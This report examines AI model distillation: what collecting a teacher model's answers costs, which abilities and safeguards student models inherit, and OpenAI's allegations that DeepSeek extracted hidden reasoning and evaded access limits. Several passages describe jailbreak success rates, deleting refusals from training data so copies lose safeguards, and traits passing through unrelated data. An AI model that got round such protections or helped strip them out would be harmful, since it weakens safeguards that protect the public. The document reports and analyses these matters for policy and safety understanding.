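| 20,000 output tokens at $15 per million | $45,000 | $3.9 million |
| 5,000 output tokens at $15, plus 30,000 input tokens at $3 per million | $24,750 | $2.15 million |

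The last row is probably the most realistic for coding sessions, where each request repeats much of the session so far. Grading would differ, since it has long inputs and short outputs. Resellers may charge more or less than the developer.

Filtering raises the price of usable data. If a distiller keeps one answer in four, each usable answer costs 30 cents instead of 7.5 cents. There are also fewer examples than exchanges when a task takes many steps. At 50 exchanges per coding session, 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 sessions. If each exchange were a single answer, 13 million would make a dataset 16 times the size of DeepSeek's R1 data, and 150,000 would make one less than a fifth its size.

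DeepSeek's set of answers would cost about $65,000 at $15 per million tokens, not counting rejected answers. The company estimated its actual cost at $10,000, assuming it rented GPUs, the chips used to train and run models, for 5,000 hours at $2 an hour. The cost was this low because DeepSeek had already built the teacher model. Training R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, cost another $284,000 at the same hourly rate.

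These sums leave out the student's own training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that rule, three passes through DeepSeek's set with a model of 32 billion weights would take about 1,700 GPU hours, or $3,400 at the same rent, if the chips ran at around 40% of their top speed. Reinforcement learning costs far more because the student has to generate all its attempts. Training R1-Zero alone took 101,000 GPU hours. A distiller also has to pay for staff, for collecting and checking the questions, and for experiments that fail.

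The largest cost left out is usually the base model, the pretrained model the student starts from. DeepSeek's $294,000 total for R1 does not include pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A company can avoid that cost by downloading a base model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama for its six students.

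## How much ability and how many safeguards the copy inherits

Buying a model's answers costs far less than pretraining a model, but training a student model on many answers does not guarantee that it will be capable. The gain depends on which skill the distiller wants to copy, what form the answers take and how capable the student already was.

### Style without knowledge

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. The makers of one of them, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims by training their own imitators on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. These models had 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights and were trained on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers,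 who didn't know which answers were ChatGPT's, rated around 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The same students did badly on benchmarks. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights scored 20 before this training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Coding and problem solving did not improve either. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the trained student did so 81% of the time. Crowd workers who lacked expertise or time often mistook a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one.

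Narrow training worked better: when Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, the 13-billion-weight student's score rose from 20 to 27, closing more than half the gap with ChatGPT. Switching to a larger base model also helped much more than adding more conversations. The team concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of imitating ChatGPT. However, the conversations contained ordinary answers rather than long reasoning traces, and the students received no reinforcement learning, which the team named as a possible improvement.

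### What reasoning traces add

Training on traces from reasoning models produced much larger gains, sometimes with very little data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They discarded most questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then selected 1,000 examples across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

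On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. The researchers then raised it to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%, without further training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their software could block it and add the word "Wait", which often made the model recheck its work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, training and this technique together produced a smaller gain, from 49.0% to 59.6%.

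The student probably learned a way of working more than new mathematics. Training on all 59,000 examples gave little further benefit, and only 53.6% of the selected traces reached the right answer. Careful selection still mattered, because 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results. The competition had only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two could be luck, but a gain of seven is less likely to be.

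The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on results like these to describe distillation as a cheap way to gain powerful capabilities, even from closed models. The low cost does not include the student model's earlier training, which Alibaba had already paid for.

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives the scores, in percent, from DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning alone, along with those of the company's other students and the teacher:

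| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
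| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat its counterpart by almost 26 points on the AIME. Other teams have not always found such a large advantage. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, using a model of 24 billion weights, the distilled version averaged 60.71 and the other 58.91. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning usually beat distillation when both used the same questions, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. Its teacher models had at most 14 billion weights and were much weaker than R1, which may explain part of the difference.

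### Coding agents

Open experiments suggest that coding and tool use, the main targets of the campaigns Anthropic reported, transfer too. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes more than 200,000 sessions in nine languages, recorded from MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Agents trained on them solved up to 61.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in software projects, and up to 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro. *Open-SWE-Traces* warns that the students probably inherit the teachers' systematic errors as well.

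Session records can also make a student worse. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), training a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on sessions from a 27-billion-weight Qwen model lowered its scores on all three benchmarks by 1.4% to 3.1%. The researchers had deliberately kept sessions in which the teacher failed or ran out of room. They expect that training only on successful sessions would recover part of the loss, but they did not test this. A distiller who buys coding sessions therefore probably needs working tests to tell which sessions succeeded, and such tests take effort to build.

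The choice of student model also matters. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) applied the same combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to two Qwen3 models. The model with 4 billion weights solved 38.9% of SWE-bench Verified, and the model with 30 billion solved 63.5%. The larger model uses only about 3 billion weights for each token, fewer than the smaller model, so its advantage may come from what it has stored rather than from more computation per token. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

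### What the base model has to supply

DeepSeek's Qwen students improved steadily with size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found the same pattern in a far simpler setting, using puzzles and models, the smallest of which had about 680,000 weights. The gap between student and teacher shrank as the student grew, and eventually disappeared.

A stronger teacher does not always make up for a weak student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students tend to learn better from small teachers, and large students from large ones. A 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model gained more from a large teacher's traces than a general model of the same size. The paper suggests that small general models may lack the background knowledge to follow the traces.

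*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B, a student model with about 3 billion weights, was trained on traces from three recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On grade-school mathematics problems, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on a teacher's traces. The gain was much smaller on the harder MATH benchmark, where the student scored 11.3% after training on answers and 12.1% to 16.3% after training on traces.

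These results make sense if a student can learn a new method more easily than a large body of new facts. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this directly in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They invented 25 "facts", each a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorize them. The student first learned 20 of the tables and how to apply several in a chain, where each step uses the result of the step before. They then taught one copy of the student the other five tables and another copy to handle branching calculations, in which a model must combine an earlier result with a later one. These copies became the teachers, guiding the student's own attempts through on-policy distillation.

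Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns that neither they nor the teacher had practised. Students of a teacher with nothing new to teach solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered only 13.1% of single questions about those tables and 0.5% of chains built from them. Results were similar with real material. Scores in competition mathematics rose by 6.5 points, but recall of recent facts did not improve.

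Part of this limit came from the training formula. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, there are two common ways to measure the mismatch:

reverse KL = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

forward KL = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Tang and Yang's main experiments used reverse KL, which weights each option by the student's own probability. An option that the student almost never picks therefore has little influence. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 97%, the student gives it 0.1%, and both spread the rest evenly over the other nine digits. Forward KL would push the student's score for the right digit up about 90 times as hard as reverse KL would. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, much of the factual transfer returned.

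Ordinary training on saved answers behaves like the forward version because it raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote. It can therefore add facts, but only those in the answers. This fits the results from 2023. General conversations did not help on Natural Questions because they rarely included the facts it tested, but several thousand questions of the right kind did help. A few hundred thousand answers can cover a narrow subject well, but they cannot replace pretraining on trillions of tokens.

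Distillation may extend the range of problems a model can solve only when the training examples supply new knowledge, and otherwise just make the model more reliable. Researchers often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model beat its base model even when both had many attempts, so it could solve problems that the base model could not. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) trained a 1.5B model on reasoning patterns while trying to exclude new knowledge. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but the range of problems the model could solve with repeated attempts did not grow. According to the second paper, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples probably supplied new knowledge as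 well as reasoning habits, which would explain the different results.

The student therefore gains most when it has the necessary knowledge but uses it poorly. A company with a strong base model can get more from the same answers than one with a weak model. So a large improvement after distillation does not prove that most of the ability came from the teacher.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

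The US official claimed that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, but the two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic takes a position between them, saying that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its post gives the number of exchanges but does not measure how much they improved any model.

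In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert tried to judge the effect from those counts. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a new model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 billion to 400 billion. By comparison, Ai2 used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3. Even at 5,000 tokens per exchange, the two companies would have collected about 82 billion. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not consider it crucial to the companies' abilities.

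In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that the effect is shrinking. A teacher's answers are most useful early in post-training, especially when a developer enters a field where it has little experience, such as advanced physics. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. He also noted that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as the research on small students suggests.

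*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an author at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models would not seriously hold Chinese companies back. They could pay Chinese experts to write training examples, as American companies pay experts through data suppliers. They could also start reinforcement learning without a teacher model's traces, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

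R1-Zero's results support part of that argument. It scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, almost as high as R1's 79.8%, but it scored far lower than R1 on tests of instruction following (46.6% against 83.3%) and code editing (12.2% against 53.3%). Reinforcement learning alone produced strong mathematical reasoning but left much of the work of building a useful assistant undone. Answers from a teacher model can help with that work, as can examples written by people.

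Nobody in this dispute is neutral. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the US government wants to justify its chip controls. Lambert and the Zyphra author both work for organizations that train on other models' outputs. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" even though they favour sanctions.

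Public benchmark scores cannot settle how much ability a copy inherits. SCSP, an American policy organization, compares the leading American and Chinese models in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It uses an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. From a chart, SCSP estimated the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158, but it leaves out newer releases, so the gap between today's leading models may be different.

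The gap would narrow whether Chinese companies copied answers, improved their own methods or did both, and SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not establish the cause. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 and widened during 2025, but individual releases move it so much that the trend is little evidence about copying. Kimi K3's closeness to Fable 5 is also weak evidence that Moonshot copied that model. Lambert thinks K3 came out too soon for Fable 5 to have been its teacher, although earlier Claude models could have been.

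The index may also overstate how similar the models are. Lambert believes Chinese companies prepare for benchmarks in ways that make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Distillation can add to this problem. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's knowledge of a benchmark can pass to its students and raise their scores. The most knowledge passed through natural-language answers, but scores improved even when students trained on number sequences.

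A convincing test would train the same large model twice, once with the American models' answers and once with the best available alternative. Only the developer has the data to do this properly. Without such a test, the experiments make it plausible that distillation helped, particularly for MiniMax and Moonshot, but they do not show that it was the main cause.

### Which safeguards survive

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread with many protections "stripped out entirely". The copy clearly does not inherit filters that run as separate software, because it is trained on the teacher's answers, which do not contain them.

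Such filters can greatly reduce unsafe answers. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, and to 85.9% when the testers added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). With DeepSeek's filter, the figures fell to 8.5% and 4.3%. DeepSeek advises companies that offer open models to add a comparable filter.

A student model can pick up its teacher's trained refusals because they appear in the teacher's answers. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models produced less toxic text when trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because the students learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does. In that case, contrary to Anthropic's general claim, distillation transferred some of the teacher's caution along with its style.

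A distiller who wants programming or mathematical ability will collect few refusals, because the questions are mostly harmless. The usual quality checks remove the refusals that do occur. DeepSeek's check for correct answers, for example, would have removed any refusal to solve a mathematics problem. A distiller could also search for common refusal phrases and delete the answers that contain them. The student model would then learn the skill from data with few or no examples of the teacher refusing.

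Studies of trained student models have had mixed results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six pairs of models before and after distillation and found that they generally became worse at refusing risky questions. In one set of results, refusal rates ranged from 26% to 33% before distillation and from 20% to 28% after. In another, they ranged from 72% to 90% before and from 81% to 89% after, so the loss varied by kind of question.

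*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic output slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). They protected private information much better, leaking it 49.7% of the time in one attack, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. Other ways of training a model to reason, including reinforcement learning, moved toxicity further from the baseline than distillation did, so a developer can weaken safeguards without copying another model.

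A student model trained on refusals may still learn them badly. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers tried to transfer a teacher's refusals to three small models and made all three easier to jailbreak. When they kept only simple refusals in the training data, two of the models became safer than before training, while the third was still somewhat less safe. The researchers concluded that better data selection could reduce the safety problem, but all three models still lost some mathematical ability.

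*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests one reason copied refusals may be fragile. In the Llama 8B student distilled from R1, the decision to refuse depended heavily on the first sentence of the reasoning trace. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that the student may have learned to imitate the form of careful thought without all its function, though the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm this.

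### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

A student can also pick up a teacher's tendencies from data that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the best-known example, a set of experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes expressed a love of cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

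Most of the controlled evidence for this effect comes from teachers and students that share a base model or are closely related, so it is less relevant to a Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers. The 2026 paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The paper's explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

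*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) examined a case closer to commercial distillation, in which the teacher and student models came from different families. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people when pursuing a goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered the same science and knowledge questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained several smaller models on each set.

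The student models picked up some of their teacher's caution about harm, or lack of it. In a test where a model must choose between its assigned goal and people's safety, IBM's Granite 8B avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the less cautious one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The students also did not differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests, so learning from a cautious teacher did not reliably teach them to refuse.

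Much of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Many were ordinary words, such as "how" or "rather". Leaving all of these tokens out of training cut the difference between the students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. A distiller could not find these tokens by reading the answers, and the researchers could find them only because they had both teachers. The same mechanism might make a student trained on Claude's answers more cautious in some respects, although Tang and Yen did not test Claude.

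### What the student's developer decides

The student's developer chooses its base model, its training data and any safety training that follows, which makes it hard to blame distillation alone for an unsafe model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but without a filter V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak questions and R1 to 85.9%. The difference must come from how DeepSeek trained them after pretraining.

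A developer can add safeguards after distillation, but they may make the model less useful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of R1's distilled Qwen 7B student. Both were better than the original student at refusing harmful goals hidden across a long text, but they also rejected 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training an R1-distilled model on safety examples written by Qwen3-8B improved its safety by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning. Training it on examples it wrote itself largely avoided this loss. A company racing to match a rival's benchmark scores has a reason to skip safety training that weakens reasoning, whether or not it copied the rival.

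Tang and Yen also tried to make the students of their harm-accepting teacher safer. Supervised safety training instead made them avoid harm less often. Training them to prefer safer answers over less safe ones made them avoid harm more often, but still less often than students of the unaltered teacher did after the same training.

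## OpenAI's allegation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation, and it has since accused DeepSeek's employees of disguising their access to its models. The dispute mixes three separate claims: that DeepSeek's staff queried OpenAI's models, that the answers entered DeepSeek's training data, and that R1's ability depended on them. The public record gives fairly good support for the claim about queries but little for the claim about R1's ability.

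### January 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a model without R1's long reasoning, less than a month before R1. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1 and V3 comparable to GPT-4o, at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, investors sold American technology shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025) noted in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that he gave no details. 404 Media quoted a longer passage in which Sacks described a student model sending its parent model millions of questions until it could "essentially mimic the reasoning process".

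OpenAI's public statement was more guarded, saying that companies in China, "and others", were constantly trying to distill leading American models. Lincoln Daily News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* pointed out that the statement did not name DeepSeek. OpenAI went further in telling the Financial Times that it had found evidence linking DeepSeek to distillation, but Data Center Dynamics noted that it offered no proof. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer emailed questions on 29 January, when the Lunar New Year holiday was starting in China.

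The most concrete claim came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, through unnamed sources. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* reported that Microsoft was investigating large amounts of data that its security researchers had seen leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024. Data Center Dynamics wrote that Microsoft believed the accounts were affiliated with DeepSeek, while The Decoder called them only "possibly linked" and added that Microsoft and OpenAI had blocked them. Bloomberg's sources said the activity could violate OpenAI's terms, or could indicate that the group had tried to remove OpenAI's limits on how much data it could obtain.

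Nobody has said publicly how much data "large amounts" was or what prompts were sent from the accounts. The dates fit distillation, because answers collected that autumn could have been used in the last stages of V3's training and throughout R1's. They also fit ordinary testing, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and any rival would have wanted to measure its performance. The prompts would help distinguish between the two explanations, since a benchmark consists of a fixed list of known questions and a training set needs many thousands of new ones.

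### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025, the US House Select Committee on China published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. *DeepSeek Unmasked* judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. The most specific support was a statement from OpenAI, which made two allegations it had not made in January. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had got around protections in its models to extract the models' reasoning. It also said the employees had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.

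The allegation about reasoning fills a gap in Sacks's earlier claim. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces from its customers, so they could not have collected them through ordinary use. If DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's reasoning, someone first had to make o1 reveal it. However, OpenAI told the committee only that such outputs can speed up the development of a reasoning model, not that they had been used to train R1.

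### DeepSeek's answer to the reviewers

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. During the review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so the referees could not check this claim against the data.

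DeepSeek also said that it trained V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath both V3 and R1, "exclusively" on web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data" (quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*). But the R1 paper says that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately included such material.

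These statements do not cover all of R1's training. The denial concerns reasoning examples, and the description of web pages and e-books concerns pretraining. R1 also learned from examples of writing, factual questions and similar tasks, which DeepSeek took from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the answers for these tasks and people checked them. Whether V2.5 was trained on output from OpenAI's models is therefore also relevant, but its training data is not public either.

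A third party could also have supplied DeepSeek with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it licenses proprietary datasets from outside providers, and these might contain GPT-4 answers even if no DeepSeek employee ever opened an OpenAI account. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

### The letter of February 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject in a letter to the Select Committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free ride" on the work of American laboratories. It said it had detected new, disguised methods of evading its defences. *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says OpenAI presented these efforts as work on a successor to R1, so the letter is mostly about conduct after R1's release.

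In its main charge, OpenAI wrote that it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions" (quoted by The News from a Reuters report). The methods included "obfuscated third-party routers", services that pass a request along and hide where it came from. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to query American models automatically and collect the answers "for distillation" (quoted by Just Security). Sending requests from code is the normal use of an API, so this accusation depends on the alleged purpose, and OpenAI did not explain in that sentence how it knew the purpose.

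The letter also made two claims that do not single out DeepSeek. One concerns networks of unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services. The other, quoted by Computer Weekly, is that Chinese actors had moved beyond reasoning traces to multi-stage processes. The quoted passage does not give the basis for this second claim. OpenAI can see the requests and answers on its own service, but not the data cleaning and training that a rival does on its own machines. OpenAI might have inferred those later stages from the kind of answers the accounts requested, from published Chinese papers or from people with inside knowledge.

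Some readers overstated the evidence in the letter. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, has a section headed "OpenAI Provides New Evidence of DeepSeek's Distillation", but the section lists allegations by OpenAI, Microsoft and unnamed AI developers. Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times (2026). He stated as fact the claim that OpenAI had supported least. OpenAI declined Bloomberg's request for comment on the letter, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The Chinese Embassy in Washington, which speaks for the government rather than the company, has denied accusations of this kind, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual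 property, as TechRadar reported.

In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful released model. According to Reuters' summary in NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, people with direct knowledge said that Astra's outputs had helped to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, which came out on 17 October. Astra had then been available for only about six weeks. That is too short to pretrain a large model but long enough to fine-tune an existing one, and the name suggests an update of V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cautioned that no publicly available technical evidence verified the allegations. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek immediately commented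 to Reuters.

### What each side has published

| Claim | Who made it | What they published | DeepSeek's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts linked to DeepSeek withdrew large amounts of data in late 2024 | Microsoft, through unnamed sources | No requests, account records or volumes | No immediate reply |
| Staff extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models | OpenAI, April 2025 | A statement to Congress | Denied that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples |
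| Staff used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter data | OpenAI, April 2025 | A statement to Congress | Its R1 paper describes only fixed rules and its own models in this role |
| Web pages carried OpenAI's answers into V3-Base | DeepSeek, in the R1 paper | Its own description | Admitted, as unintended |
| Staff used disguised routers and wrote code to collect outputs | OpenAI, February 2026 | A letter to Congress | No immediate reply |
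| V4.1-Flash 1017 benefited from Astra's outputs | Unnamed people cited by The Information, October 2026 | No technical evidence | No immediate reply |

OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold its records. Publishing them would show DeepSeek how OpenAI detected its accounts, and might expose other customers' data. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the accusation, because DeepSeek gives away models that compete with OpenAI's paid products. Readers who cannot inspect the records have to weigh OpenAI's knowledge of its own traffic against that interest.

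### The queries

DeepSeek's paper shows that it obtained answers from OpenAI's models. It tested R1 on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using GPT-4 Turbo to judge the responses, as is standard for both. This was testing rather than distillation, but it means the dispute is about the scale, purpose and disguise of DeepSeek's queries, not whether it made any.

OpenAI and Microsoft are well placed to know how large the alleged distillation was and whether it was disguised, because they can see how an account registered, how it paid and what it sent. They have repeated the accusation for more than a year, and Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude in the same month as OpenAI's letter. Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told the Senate in April 2026 that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese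 AI companies (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, and her evidence comes mostly from the accusing companies' own disclosures. She considers Anthropic's the most detailed.

The allegation is weakest on attribution, because OpenAI has not described how it tied these accounts to DeepSeek's employees. Routers that hide the source of a request also hide it from OpenAI, so it must have used some other means. Even so, people at DeepSeek likely queried OpenAI's models heavily and against the rules.

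### The training data

DeepSeek has admitted that some of OpenAI's answers entered V3-Base through the web. This proves little about misconduct, but it makes one popular piece of evidence much weaker. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* mentioned reports that DeepSeek's chatbot cited OpenAI's policies in its replies. A model could learn to do this from conversations pasted on public pages as well as from answers that DeepSeek collected itself.

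It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek deliberately used OpenAI's outputs in training, because OpenAI can show that answers left its servers, but only DeepSeek knows which files it trained on. The direct evidence is OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek staff used OpenAI's models to grade answers and prepare training data. This contradicts DeepSeek's paper if the work was for R1, but both accounts could be true if it was for another model or an abandoned experiment.

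This would make a lawsuit difficult. An expert interviewed in the University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek* expected the burden of proof to fall on OpenAI, and noted that DeepSeek had made only its final model public. A court could order DeepSeek to hand over its data, but enforcing the order in China would be harder. It is plausible that DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, given how many queries OpenAI and Microsoft describe and how useful the answers would have been, but public evidence does not prove it.

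### R1's ability

R1-Zero is the best evidence that R1 did not need reasoning from OpenAI's models, because it nearly matched R1 in competition mathematics after reinforcement learning alone. Outsiders can test the general method without trusting DeepSeek, since the base model, V3-Base, has open weights and the paper describes the training.

R1-Zero does not rule out every kind of dependence on OpenAI's models. It started from V3-Base, which may have learned some reasoning from OpenAI answers on the web pages in its training data. It was also much weaker than R1 at following instructions and editing code, where training on another model's answers would have helped most. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's answers, this probably did more to make R1 a better assistant, or to speed up its development, than to improve its mathematics.

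In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the US Commerce Secretary about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. Records the committee obtained show that Nvidia provided technical support to improve and jointly design R1, according to The Straits Times. This support could account for some of the low cost that FDD links to distillation.

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Five months earlier, Toner had told the Senate that public information did not show how much distillation mattered, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. For R1, her judgement fits the published experiments better than the advisory's does.

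### What the $5.6 million covers

Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from a single number. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had put the cost of training at $5.576 million, and many people read this as the price of building a model as good as America's best. DeepSeek arrived at it by counting the hours that its H800 chips, made by Nvidia, spent on the final training of V3 and multiplying by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

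| Stage of V3's training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million figure is for V3. The extra training for R1 cost another $294,000, calculated the same way. The V3 figure leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips, and DeepSeek states in its report that the figure also excludes earlier research and trial runs. A company repeating the work from scratch would have to spend far more, whether or not DeepSeek copied anyone.

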